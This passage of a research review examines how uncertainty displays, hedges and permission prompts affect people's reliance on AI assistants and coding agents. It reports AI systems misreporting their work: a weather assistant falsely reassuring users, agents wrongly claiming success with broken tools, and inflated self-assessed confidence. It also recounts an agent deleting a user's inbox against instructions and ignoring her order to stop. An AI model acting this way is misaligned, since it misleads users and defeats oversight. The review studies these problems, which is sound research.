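| Alerts and the product's full instructions | 0 of 66 | 0% |
| Alerts and neutral instructions | 0 of 69 | 88% |
| No alerts, neutral instructions | 26 of 69 | 97% |
| No alerts, told to say so | 31 of 69 | 100% |

Without the alerts, the assistant described calm conditions or said there was no immediate threat in 26 of 69 cases. Telling it to say that it could not see live alerts did not help. Only 12 answers were classed as admitting this, and 31 were falsely reassuring, an increase that chance could explain. At least in this product, the assistant reported its uncertainty poorly even when instructed to do so.

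The severity ratings were little better as a signal. When there was no alert, the assistant without alert data still rated the danger above "none" almost every time. Counting all of these ratings as false alarms is a broad definition, since it includes "minor". Supplying the alerts removed the false reassurance but left most of these false alarms. They disappeared only with the full instructions, which included a sentence telling the model to say plainly when there were no alerts and not to invent urgency. A further test showed that this sentence accounted for part of the improvement.

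The rating scale ran from "none" to "extreme" and had no level for "unknown". A model that must choose from such a scale will output a level even when it lacks the information to choose one. The unlit light strip was ambiguous in a similar way. For places outside the United States, the product avoids this by sending the model a message that there is no coverage instead of an empty list of alerts.

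Models do better when they can detect that something has failed. A broken tool can return an error message, but if an alert never arrives, the model has nothing to report. Fadurudeen cites a test of 100 tasks with broken tools, in which AI agents wrongly claimed success 22.8 per cent of the time. Telling the agents to be open about failures cut this to 9.3 per cent, and a structured format for evidence cut it to 0.8 per cent.

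The weather figures come from a pilot study of one model, and newer models may do better. Fadurudeen built the assistant and labelled all the answers alone. In a first pass, the full product gave false reassurance in 6 of 66 cases. Fadurudeen then wrote the final categories, under which the count fell to zero, so the zero in the first row is less reliable than the large numbers below it. An automatic search for telltale phrases missed 53 of the 57 falsely reassuring answers, because none of them stated outright that there was no alert. A company that monitored its assistant with such a search would have concluded that false reassurance was rare.

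## How people respond to uncertainty shown in AI answers

A designer who has an estimate of how likely an AI answer is to be wrong can show it to readers in several ways. An example from *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) illustrates the differences. The researchers asked people whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved the drug spironolactone for treating acne, and the AI wrongly answered yes.

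The answer went on to explain, correctly, that the drug works against androgens (male hormones) and so reduces the oil that skin produces. Doctors do prescribe spironolactone for acne, but "off-label", for a use the FDA has not approved. One of the sources under the answer even had "off-label use" in its title.

### One wrong answer, four displays

| Display | What the reader sees | What she has to work out |
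|---|---|---|
| Hedging sentence | "I'm not sure, but it seems like spironolactone is FDA-approved for acne." | Whether to doubt the answer, and which part |
| One score | "Uncertainty: 55%" below the answer | Whether 55 is high enough to act on, and which part is doubtful |
| Score per step | A diagram with "approved for acne" at 55%, "works against androgens" at 10% and "reduces oil" at 15% | How the steps support the answer, and which one to check |
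| Coloured words | "approved" in dark red, "particular" in pale red | Which coloured words matter, and which claim each belongs to |

People in the experiment saw the single score of 55 per cent. The other numbers and colours are illustrative.

The hedge takes about a second to read, and readers don't have to learn what it means. But it covers the whole answer, including the correct explanation of how the drug works, so a reader who decides to check has to guess where to begin.

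The single score shows her how much doubt there is, but she has to decide what to do about it. If she takes it literally on a yes-or-no question, 55 per cent uncertainty means that "no" is slightly more likely to be right than "yes", so she could switch to "no" and answer correctly without looking anything up. She could also read the score as "fairly unsure" and stay with "yes".

Step scores show the user that the drug's approval is doubtful but the biology is not, so she could settle the matter by checking the drug's official label. But she has to read a diagram as well as the answer, just as a driver with separate levels for steering and braking has more to interpret.

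Colouring uncertain words puts the warning where the user is already reading. However, the colour often comes from the model's word probabilities, so a word can turn red because of a harmless choice between "particular" and "especially". And once the model has wrongly written "approved", later mentions of approval become more predictable, so "formal approval" in the next paragraph may stay uncoloured even though it repeats the mistake.

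### Hedges that carried no information

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested hedging sentences on 404 people in the United States. Everyone answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could consult any source. Three of the four groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four right and four wrong. The researchers took these answers from Microsoft's Copilot in July 2023 and changed them only slightly.

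In two of the groups, half the answers opened with a hedge. One group saw first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but it seems like", and the other saw impersonal ones such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

| Group | Same answer as the AI | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
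| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The figures come from separate statistical models, so the last two columns do not average exactly to the overall accuracy.

People who saw first-person hedges agreed with the AI less often and got more questions right than people who saw no hedges, and both differences were statistically significant. The effects of impersonal hedges were smaller and not statistically significant. The two kinds of hedge also did not differ significantly from each other on either measure, so these results are only limited evidence that the wording of a hedge matters.

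People's comments suggest why the first-person version may work better. About 21 per cent of those who saw it attributed the uncertainty to the AI's limitations, compared with 7 per cent of those who saw the impersonal version. People who saw the impersonal version more often blamed a hard question or conflicting sources, which give less reason to doubt this particular AI.

First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system. On a five-point scale, people rated their willingness at 2.91 on average with first-person hedges, compared with 3.25 without hedges and 3.36 with impersonal ones. A company that wants more people to use its system therefore has a reason to choose impersonal hedges, even though they helped less.

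Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was as likely to be right as any other. People did better because the hedges made them more careful in general. People in the first-person group were more careful even with answers that had no hedge. When an AI answer without a hedge was wrong, 43.6 per cent of their own answers were correct, compared with 33.0 per cent in the group that never saw a hedge.

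General caution pays when half of the answers are wrong, but most people would not keep using an assistant that bad. The results from the impersonal group give a rough idea of when a hedge is worth adding. When the AI was wrong, a hedge raised people's accuracy from 32.8 to 48.0 per cent. When the AI was right, it lowered their accuracy from 94.8 to 83.1 per cent. If q is the chance that an answer is wrong, adding a hedge changes expected accuracy, in percentage points, by

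$$15.2q - 11.7(1-q)$$

By this calculation, putting an impersonal hedge on every answer improves people's accuracy only if the AI is wrong on more than about 43 per cent of questions. For first-person hedges, the threshold is around 30 per cent. If the AI were wrong on one question in twenty, impersonal hedges on every answer would lower people's accuracy by about ten points. The estimates behind these thresholds are imprecise, and the calculation treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, which is rarely true of medical advice. Still, hedging every answer would probably do harm once a model is right most of the time.

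### A fixed reminder and coloured words

Bo, Wan and Anderson later compared several displays in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They gave 400 people two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and two photographs of jars of beans to count by eye. People answered each question alone, then saw advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers made the advice on the logic questions correct half the time.

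One group saw the advice unaltered. A second group saw the same advice followed by a one-sentence reminder to verify it. For a third group, words appeared in pink if the model had given them a probability below about 61 per cent, and in red if below about 37 per cent. The fourth group saw an argument that never stated its conclusion, so they had to work out which answer it supported.

For the logic questions, the table covers only cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer:

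| Group | Adopted the advice when it was right | Kept their own answer when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 56% |
| Coloured words | 52% | 62% |
| Unstated conclusion | 58% | 63% |

With coloured words, people resisted wrong advice 18 points more often, a significant difference (p = 0.01), but they also took right advice 14 points less often. The second difference was not significant, but if it is real, it cancels most of the benefit. The colours seem to have made people warier of the advice as a whole, without helping them tell good advice from bad.

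Only the plain reminder significantly improved the balance between adopting right advice and wrong advice. None of the displays significantly changed how many logic questions people got right, partly because people's first answers were right only 36 per cent of the time, so many who took wrong advice were replacing one wrong answer with another.

On the jars, no display improved the balance. People who saw coloured words also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people who saw it plain. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after they chose wrongly between their own answer and the advice than after they chose correctly.

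The reminder was the same on every piece of advice, so it carried no more information than Kim and colleagues' random hedges. Bo and colleagues also cite a classroom study in which a similar disclaimer reduced students' reliance on wrong AI guidance. Designers can therefore attribute a benefit to the information in an uncertainty display only if the display works better than a fixed warning, but most experiments compare it only with no display.

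However, the evidence for the reminder is modest. The main result is only just significant (p = 0.04), the researchers did not correct for making many comparisons, and each person answered only two questions of each kind. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a warning that never changes, as they do with other alarms.

### Coloured numbers in a search tool

Coloured marks worked much better when they covered only the numbers the decision depended on. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked people to imagine running a delivery service and choose between pairs of cars. The better car had more cargo space for its length.

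In the first experiment, 90 people made five such choices using either a conventional search engine or a tool built on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model. People averaged 1.6 minutes per choice with the language model and 3.4 minutes with the search engine. Accuracy was about the same with both tools on the first four choices, where the model was usually right.

The fifth choice involved a Toyota 4Runner, and the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up, although the task called for the figure with the seats folded. Of the people using the model, 47 per cent chose correctly, compared with 93 per cent of those using the search engine. Of the 51 people with the model, 30 asked it a single question, and 23 of them received a wrong answer and accepted it. Yet both groups rated their tool about equally reliable.

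In the second experiment, 120 people used a language model to make three choices. One group saw plain text. A second group saw a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50 per cent or less. A third group saw these measurements in red and the rest in green.

| Experiment | Tool | Correct when the model was usually right | Correct on the choice where it tended to err |
|---|---|---|---|
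| First | Search engine | 92.3% | 93% |
| First | Language model | 95.3% | 47% |
| Second | Language model, plain text | high, similar in all three groups | 26% |
| Second | Language model, red marks | high, similar in all three groups | 53% |
| Second | Language model, red and green marks | high, similar in all three groups | 58% |

The second experiment used GPT-3, an even older model, because researchers could not access GPT-3.5's word probabilities. The two experiments are therefore not directly comparable.

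People who saw coloured marks improved because they asked follow-up questions. Spatharioti and colleagues looked at people who began by asking the model to compare both cars at once. On the second choice, where the first answer was usually right, 5 of 24 people with coloured marks asked a useful follow-up question. On the third, where the first answer was often wrong and marked in red, 15 of 31 did. Without marks, only 2 of 19 people followed up on either choice. This is better evidence for the marks than a general rise in caution would be, because people checked more when they had more reason to.

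The researchers had also made the task unusually favourable to the marks. They gave the model the correct measurements for everything except the first question about the third pair, so an error was likely to appear in red, and anyone who asked again could get the right number within seconds. Even so, more than 40 per cent of the people shown the marks chose the wrong car. In ordinary use, a model may be wrong with high confidence or repeat the mistake when asked again.

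Spatharioti and colleagues also tried schemes with more than two colours in pilot tests and found them less effective. They give no figures, but the finding is a reason to be cautious about showing finely graded levels in text.

Bo and colleagues' colours also came from word probabilities, but any word in an argument could be coloured. A reader who sees a measurement marked as uncertain knows what to look up. If the marked word is "therefore", she would have to recheck the reasoning, and the colour doesn't help her do that.

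The choice of what to mark also matters in programming. Spatharioti and colleagues describe an earlier study of AI-written code by Vasconcelos and colleagues. Highlighting the parts a programmer was likely to edit worked better than highlighting the parts to which the model had given a low probability. A model may give a variable name a low probability only because another name is equally good, and a warning about that doesn't help the programmer.

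*HiLDe* (2025) describes a coding assistant that highlights uncertain points and offers alternatives at each one. The programmer can see which options the model was uncertain between, which makes the highlighting much easier to act on. The researchers compared it with an assistant that had neither feature and instead offered up to five complete versions of the code. This comparison tests both features together, so it cannot show what the highlighting contributes by itself.

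### A score for the answer, each step or each word

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang compared three granularities in one experiment. They gave 192 people eight yes-or-no medical questions, including the one about spironolactone, with answers written by GPT-4o-mini. Half of the answers were wrong. People could open links or search the web before they decided. Each group had 48 people. None of the participants had a medical job, and nearly all had a university degree.

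| Group | Agreed with the AI | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No display | 67.4% | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Score per step | 66.9% | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Coloured words | 73.0% | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

People who saw coloured words agreed with the AI more often than people with no display, by about six points both when the AI was right and when it was wrong. Because the AI gave equal numbers of right and wrong answers, the two increases cancelled out and accuracy stayed the same. Accuracy did not differ significantly between any of the groups.

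The rise in agreement may be due to chance. The researchers compared three displays with no display on about ten measures, and one or two of those roughly thirty comparisons would be expected to be significant by chance. If the rise is real, the coloured words made people agree more, whereas a designer would want a warning to make them agree less.

**Scores for each step** mainly reduced checking. People who saw them clicked a link on 32 per cent of questions and searched the web on 25 per cent, compared with 56 and 34 per cent for people with no display. They did not agree with the AI any more often. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the scores instead of checking elsewhere.

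Whether that was harmful depends on which checks people skipped, and the paper's figures are mixed. When the AI was right, people with step scores searched the web on about 15 per cent of questions, compared with 27 per cent without a display. When it was wrong, they searched almost as often as the others (32 and 33 per cent), so they seem to have skipped mainly searches they didn't need. But link use fell most when the AI was wrong, from about 85 to 37 clicks per hundred questions. The researchers did not test whether either pattern could be due to chance.

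These people also lost little accuracy by checking less, perhaps because checking did not help much. Some of the links were broken or irrelevant, and one person who reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident got only half of the answers right. With better sources, skipping the checks could reduce accuracy more.

People shown the single score did not agree with the AI less than people without a display, and they did not check significantly more. They were slightly less confident in their own answers, at 4.09 on a five-point scale compared with 4.25 without a display. Step scores lowered this confidence further, to 3.96, while coloured words did not change it significantly.

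Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that overconfident uncertainty estimates may explain why accuracy did not improve. That explanation does not fit the single scores very well. The four wrong answers had uncertainty scores of 87, 75, 55 and 42 per cent, and three of the four right answers had scores of 52, 21 and 7. Someone who reversed the AI's answer whenever the score was above 50, and otherwise accepted it, would have got at least five of the eight questions right, or 62.5 per cent. People in this group averaged 61.7 per cent, although they could also read the answers and search the web.

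The scores therefore contained useful information that people did not fully use. Some said they did not understand how the AI had arrived at its uncertainty. Others noticed that the uncertainty score did not always match the quality of the answer. A reader who has seen a correct answer marked 52 per cent uncertain may not want to reject the next answer because it is marked 55 per cent uncertain.

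Besides granularity, the three displays also differed in their format and in how they estimated uncertainty. The single score was a red bar under the answer, based on the model's own estimate. The step scores came from a similar estimate but appeared in an interactive diagram of claims for and against the answer. The word colouring was based on word probabilities, and readers could adjust how uncertain a word had to be before it turned red.

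Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by arguing that each granularity needs its own method and format in practice. Their results can therefore help someone choose between these three displays, but they do not show that granularity caused the differences. People may have checked less with the diagram because it gave them a convenient summary. One participant wrote that the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". Researchers could test this explanation by showing a diagram without scores, or by showing step scores as coloured sentences in the text.

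### What the marks cost in time and effort

The experiments by Kim, Bo, Spatharioti and Villavicencio and their colleagues all recorded how long people took, but none tracked eye movements. It is therefore unclear how much of any extra time people spent reading the marks and how much on useful checks. The driving studies could separate looking at the display from looking at the road.

Kim and colleagues' results suggest that hedges mainly lead people to shift time from questions without hedged answers to questions with them. People who saw impersonal hedges spent an average of 2.23 minutes on a question with a hedged answer and 1.84 minutes on one without, a difference of 23 seconds. But their average over all questions was 2.03 minutes, slightly less than the 2.13 minutes in the group that saw no hedges. This shift would be valuable if an AI hedged mostly when it was wrong, but the hedges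 in the experiment were random, so the questions that got extra time needed it no more than the others.

In Bo and colleagues' experiment, people took longer to use coloured words than plain advice, but took about as long with the fixed reminder as without one. Villavicencio and colleagues found no significant difference in time between their groups. Some readers found that the coloured words helped direct attention, while others called them "visual noise".

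In Spatharioti and colleagues' second experiment, people averaged 2.2 queries with plain text, 3.0 with red marks and 3.6 with red and green marks on the choice where the model tended to err. Compared with plain text, red marks raised accuracy by 27 percentage points and added an average of 0.8 queries, or about three extra queries for each additional correct choice. With both colours, each additional correct choice took more than four extra queries.

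If errors were rare, people would make many more extra queries for each mistake they avoided. On the two easier choices, people with marks averaged 2.7 queries and people without them averaged 2.3. Chance could explain that gap, but suppose it is real and the model errs on one search in twenty. Over twenty searches, people with red marks would make about 7.6 extra queries on the 19 good answers and 0.8 on the bad one, and would make 0.27 more correct choices on average. That is about 31 extra queries for each mistake avoided. This might still be worthwhile for someone buying a car, but it would not be for someone settling a minor curiosity.

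On the easier choices, people shown red and green marks also took significantly longer than people shown plain text, but people shown only red marks did not. Green marks add something to look at on every good answer, and there is little evidence that they help readers find the bad ones.

Researchers have studied workload less than time. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, measured workload with 18 people who had to verify long AI answers but could do only a limited amount of checking. Each person used two displays. One showed cues about the AI's confidence, while the other grouped the doubtful passages, ranked them by priority and explained what was wrong and what the reader could do about it. People checked more efficiently and reported a lower workload with the second display.

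This suggests that readers spend much of their effort deciding which marks deserve a response. A long answer with thirty red words leaves that decision to the reader. But the experiment only compared two ways of showing uncertainty, so it does not show how much work either adds to reading a plain answer.

### Whether unmarked text looks checked

Readers who see doubtful sentences marked in red may assume that the rest have been checked. *SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for estimating the uncertainty of individual passages, describes this as a risk of its method. The risk is greatest when a model repeats the same mistake in every answer, because a method that compares answers will not mark it.

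None of the experiments described here directly tested whether marking some sentences as uncertain makes readers more likely to believe unmarked sentences in the same answer. Researchers could test this by showing two groups an answer with the same unmarked wrong sentence, marking other sentences for only one group, and comparing how often each group believes the wrong sentence.

Kim and colleagues' experiment comes closest, although its hedges applied to whole answers. When the AI gave a wrong answer without a hedge, people in the impersonal group were right on 32.8 per cent of the questions, compared with 33.0 per cent in the group that never saw hedges. People apparently did not take a missing hedge as a sign that the answer was safe, and those in the first-person group were more careful even without one.

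Colours inside an answer may work differently, because the reader sees marked and unmarked text side by side. The unmarked words may have reassured people, which would explain the rise in agreement with coloured words in Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment. Readers could also remove much of the red themselves by raising the threshold. But the researchers did not ask people what they thought of the unmarked words, so this explanation is a guess.

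Spatharioti and colleagues compared red marks alone with red and green marks, but this does not settle the question either, because they arranged for the errors to come with low confidence. The comparison would have settled it if wrong numbers had often appeared in green for one group and unmarked for the other.

There is better evidence that marking text as supported can make wrong text more convincing. *HoT* (2025) presents a method that highlights the facts an AI answer takes from the question. With these highlights, people with little time recognised right answers faster and more accurately but were also more inclined to accept wrong ones. The highlights show that a fact appears in the question, but the AI can still reason badly from it.

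The same paper tests a possible remedy, in which a second AI model rates each highlight. In wrong answers, 13.8 per cent of the highlights received a low rating, compared with 6.0 per cent in right answers. But 73.0 per cent of those in wrong answers still received the highest rating, so a reader would see mostly high ratings in both cases.

In an early test, *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024), people trusted a model more with any of six displays of factuality scores than without one. The test used a single handmade answer with handmade scores. People who had first thought the answer inaccurate came to trust the model more, and those who had thought it accurate came to trust it less. Designers, however, expect marks for high confidence to raise trust and marks for low confidence to lower it, according to *Human Trust in AI Search*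 (2025).

This could mean that the scores corrected both groups, but some of the change would probably have happened anyway, because people who give an unusually high or low first rating tend to give a more moderate one the next time. That tendency is a weaker explanation for the overall rise in trust, which suggests that people may give an AI credit simply for appearing open about its weaknesses.

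Even a display that colours individual words well will leave some errors unmarked. Before building their system, Mei and colleagues asked 12 people to highlight anything doubtful in long AI answers. One of them noticed that the text described something as observed in 1054 and, a little later, as "first detected in 1968". The problem was in how the two sentences fitted together, and a model could write both dates with high confidence.

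## Which driving findings apply to AI assistants and agents

The case for an uncertainty display in a self-driving car rests on five premises:

1. The driver is busy with something else.
2. The car's uncertainty can change without her noticing.
3. Looking at the road shows her whether the car is failing, or at least what she will need to know if it does.
4. She has time to act.
5. The displayed level tracks the car's errors.

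The main simulator experiments were designed so that the first four premises held. The fifth was assumed, because the displays followed a script. The results should apply to an AI interface only to the extent that these premises hold there.

### Reading a chat answer

People who ask an AI assistant a question usually read the answer as soon as it appears, and its uncertainty stops changing once the text is complete. They have no reason to keep checking a display, so most of the argument for light strips and vibrating seats doesn't apply.

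A reader of an assistant's answer spends her attention on reading the marks and checking the marked claims. Checking is harder, because she cannot tell whether the answer is wrong by looking at it. A driver can recognise a stopped lorry without special knowledge, but a reader who sees "approved for acne" marked as doubtful has to look the drug up, and she may have asked the assistant because she knows little about drugs.

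Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance is necessary for building human-compatible AI*, point out that invented facts in a language model's output sound as fluent and confident as true ones. They also argue that people may accept an answer unchecked when checking it would take more time or mental effort than they have. A chat user rarely faces a seven-second deadline, but she may still decide that checking an answer is not worth ten minutes.

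Chat answers are closer to the Berlin chemical plant, where each alert applied to one container and did not change afterwards, than to the motorway. The Berlin findings on thresholds and numbers of levels are therefore more relevant to them than the driving findings on gaze.

### Leaving an agent to work

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or command line, and its user can do something else in the meantime. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code, the company's coding agent, worked before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, which is hardly long enough to start another job. But in early January 2026, one stretch of work in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

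People do turn to other things when using AI agents. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

An agent's uncertainty can change several times during a task. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent searching for a headmaster who had taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. Its stated confidence fell from 70 to 55 per cent over four steps, then rose to 95 per cent by the seventh. Like a driver, a user who wanted to follow these changes would have to either look often or find out about them late.

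### What looking at the agent's work reveals

Dissanayake and colleagues also had 36 people supervise a coding agent through six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code had a defect that the supplied automatic checks missed. One program was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. A participant could expose this defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

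Participants fixed only 28 of 71 hidden defects, although in 65 cases they did more than run the compulsory checks. Many reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, which might not reveal the defect. In 35 cases they produced evidence that exposed the defect, but in five of those they did not recognise it. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a defect and rated their confidence, they rated it 4 or 5 out of 5.

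Cars and agents differ most in how much it helps to get the user to look. In the fog experiment, drivers who had the heartbeat display watched the road more and took over more safely. The people supervising the coding agent looked at its work, but most of the defects remained. A display that only draws the user's eyes to the code will probably help much less than one that draws a driver's eyes to the road. A coding display also has to show which part is doubtful and, ideally, how to test it.

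### Whether there is time to act

An agent can usually stop safely and wait, which a car at 70 mph cannot do. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 per cent of the actions agents took through its programming interface appeared irreversible (sending an email to a customer, for example). But at that rate, an agent that performs 200 actions would take one or two that its user cannot undo.

The extra time also depends on the agent stopping. Yan (2026) recounts in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* how a safety researcher told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and did not stop when she told it to. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) warns that agents' mistakes are often early, confident and irreversible, made before a check on the whole system can catch them.

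### Whether the signal tracks errors

Li and colleagues tested how well an agent's uncertainty predicts failure, using five models on hard research questions. When they compared a successful run with a failed one, the successful run had the higher stated confidence at the end in about 85 per cent of cases. Halfway through, none of the signals they tested identified the successful run in more than about 60 per cent of cases, and guessing would be right in 50 per cent.

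They attribute much of this to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the agent gave up its line of search and tried another at least once in 87 per cent of runs. A low reading halfway through a run may therefore apply to an approach that the agent is about to abandon.

Suppose 40 of 100 runs will fail, the confidence scores of good and bad runs follow bell curves of equal width, and the designer sets the warning threshold to catch half of the failures. Roughly estimated, a warning at the end of the run would catch 20 failures and raise about 4 false alarms, while a warning at the halfway point would catch the same number of failures but raise about 22 false alarms.

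The percentages can also be far too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) describes a coding task on which the estimated chance of success was 72 per cent before any code existed and 78 per cent midway through. The three models studied succeeded on 22 to 35 per cent of tasks. Newer models succeed more often, but a designer would have to measure again whether their stated confidence matches their success rate.

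### Approving without reading

Agents usually ask for permission instead of displaying their uncertainty. Before running a command or opening a file, the agent prompts the user to allow or refuse the action. If almost every action triggers a prompt, users learn little from it about how risky the action is.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. That alone does not show carelessness, because most of the commands are probably harmless. In an experiment, Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers one clearly dangerous command each during a session of coding work. Only 143 of them (13.6 per cent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command appeared early in the session and about 5 per cent when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

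This looks like the cry-wolf effect, although people who had got through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start. The testers were also not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose. Anthropic had an interest in the result, which it used to justify letting an automatic reviewer replace most prompts by default. Still, that reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands, and testers would have had to be several times more careful in real work to come close to that rate.

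Developers report similar habits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents, and 64 per cent said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The figure was only slightly lower among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61 per cent) than among the rest (67 per cent).

Knowing about the risks did not seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 per cent often approved actions without close review, compared with 43 per cent of those who reported knowing of none. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions. A general warning did not help drivers in the fog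 experiment either.

Even a careful user may learn little from an approval prompt. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that these prompts show commands instead of their effects. A user who approves a routine-looking request to run a setup script authorises whatever the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) says that repeated approvals may come from habit, fatigue or pressure to keep work moving, so a company should not treat them as evidence of growing trust.

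### Ordinary users and fewer prompts

Yan studied 113 people from outside the software industry as they supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages. One group had to approve every action. A second group saw prompts only for the ten actions an AI model had picked out, including all seven that went beyond the request. A third group set rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing between "allow", "ask" and "never".

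| Group | Average number of prompts | Out-of-task actions approved when prompted | Out-of-task actions blocked in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve every action | 18.0 | 40% | 60% |
| Prompts picked by a model | 10.0 | 46% | 54% |
| Own rules | 10.9 | 67% | 40% |

People in the second group approved no fewer actions outside the task than people in the first, even though such actions made up seven in ten of their prompts, compared with seven in 18 in the first group. Based on alarm research, one would have expected the second group to take prompts more seriously, because fewer of them were needless. The prompts described each action in the same words in every group, so people could not tell from the description that a model had found the action doubtful. Removing unnecessary prompts may not be enough unless the remaining ones look like warnings.

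People in the third group chose "ask" for 81 per cent of their rules and then approved 67 per cent of what the assistant asked about. Selection partly explains that rate, since people who had chosen "never" for a category saw no prompts about it. Even counting those automatic refusals, the third group blocked the least.

An action outside the task can be welcome. Most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would appreciate. The simulation also put nobody's money or messages at risk.

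### Stepping in, and being asked

As people gain experience with an agent, they approve fewer steps individually and interrupt more often. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 per cent. Interruptions rose from 5 to about 9 per cent of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent). Experienced users seem to move from answering prompts to watching the work and stopping it when necessary, so they again have to decide when to look.

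In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65 per cent of developers had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, and 51 per cent because it changed more than they had requested. Only 34 per cent had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command. People mostly watch for the agent doing something other than what they wanted, and a percentage on a screen does not show them that.

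Watching agents is also tiring. Although 83 per cent of respondents said agents had reduced their workload, 57 per cent found it very or extremely demanding to deal with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete.

Two studies disagree about how often coding agents stop to ask for clarification, and neither shows whether they ask at the right moments. Anthropic reports that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it, and that it asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share. Agents rarely stopped to ask in these sessions, while users interrupted in 4.5 per cent of turns and objected to the agent's output in another 45.7 per cent. About 69 per cent of these data came from Claude Code, so the disagreement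 probably has more to do with the users, the tasks or the counting method than with the product.

People do engage with some requests for approval. Anthropic found that users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude Code presented, compared with 3 per cent of permission requests. Plans may need changing more often, but users can also judge a plan against what they want, which they know well.

Developers say they want to hear from the agent at such points. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57 per cent wanted it to pause when their instructions were ambiguous. *Hedwig* (2026) reports a smaller survey of 21 experienced users, 11 of whom preferred check-ins at key milestones. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) describes a browsing agent that asked only when a model predicted the user would want to step in. In preliminary results, users rated it 36.8 per cent higher than an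 earlier agent that let them intervene at any step, but the ratings did not measure whether it made fewer mistakes.

A visible failure can also make people start checking again, though perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the failure and the defect. The second figure comes from six people, so it is weak evidence.

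### An experiment that marks what the agent is unsure of

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing an uncertainty display for agents. Twelve employees of a large technology company judged finished answers from a web-browsing agent. The ordinary display showed a log of the agent's steps with screenshots. The new display also marked each requirement of the task as met, unknown or contradicted, and listed the agent's assumptions. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

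People took an average of 230 seconds to reject a wrong answer with the new display and 271 with the old one. But the published averages imply that they caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display. When they missed one, their confidence averaged 4.8 out of 7 with the new display and 3.6 with the old.

The researchers wrote the marks by hand but based them on the agent's account, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still received a green tick. The ticks may have falsely reassured people. A study of 12 people cannot settle this, but it gives reason to doubt that showing an agent's assessment of its own work will by itself improve supervision.

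### One coding task with three displays

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add refunds to an online shop and writes a report during the 40 minutes the job takes. Early on, the agent finds that her instructions do not cover where to send the refund if a customer paid partly with a gift card. It chooses the customer's bank card and builds the rest of the program on that choice.

She needs 2 minutes to decide the question, and 5 more to get back into her report if it interrupts her. A wrong choice costs her 20 minutes if she finds it in the finished program and 60 if customers find it first. With a status panel, she takes eight 10-second looks during the job and deals with the question if she sees high uncertainty. All these figures are invented, but they show how the costs compare:

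| Display | Expected cost if the choice is 40% likely to be wrong | Expected cost if it is 5% likely to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Status panel | 8.3 minutes | 4.3 minutes |
| Mark in the final report | 10 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Question at that step | 7 minutes | 7 minutes |

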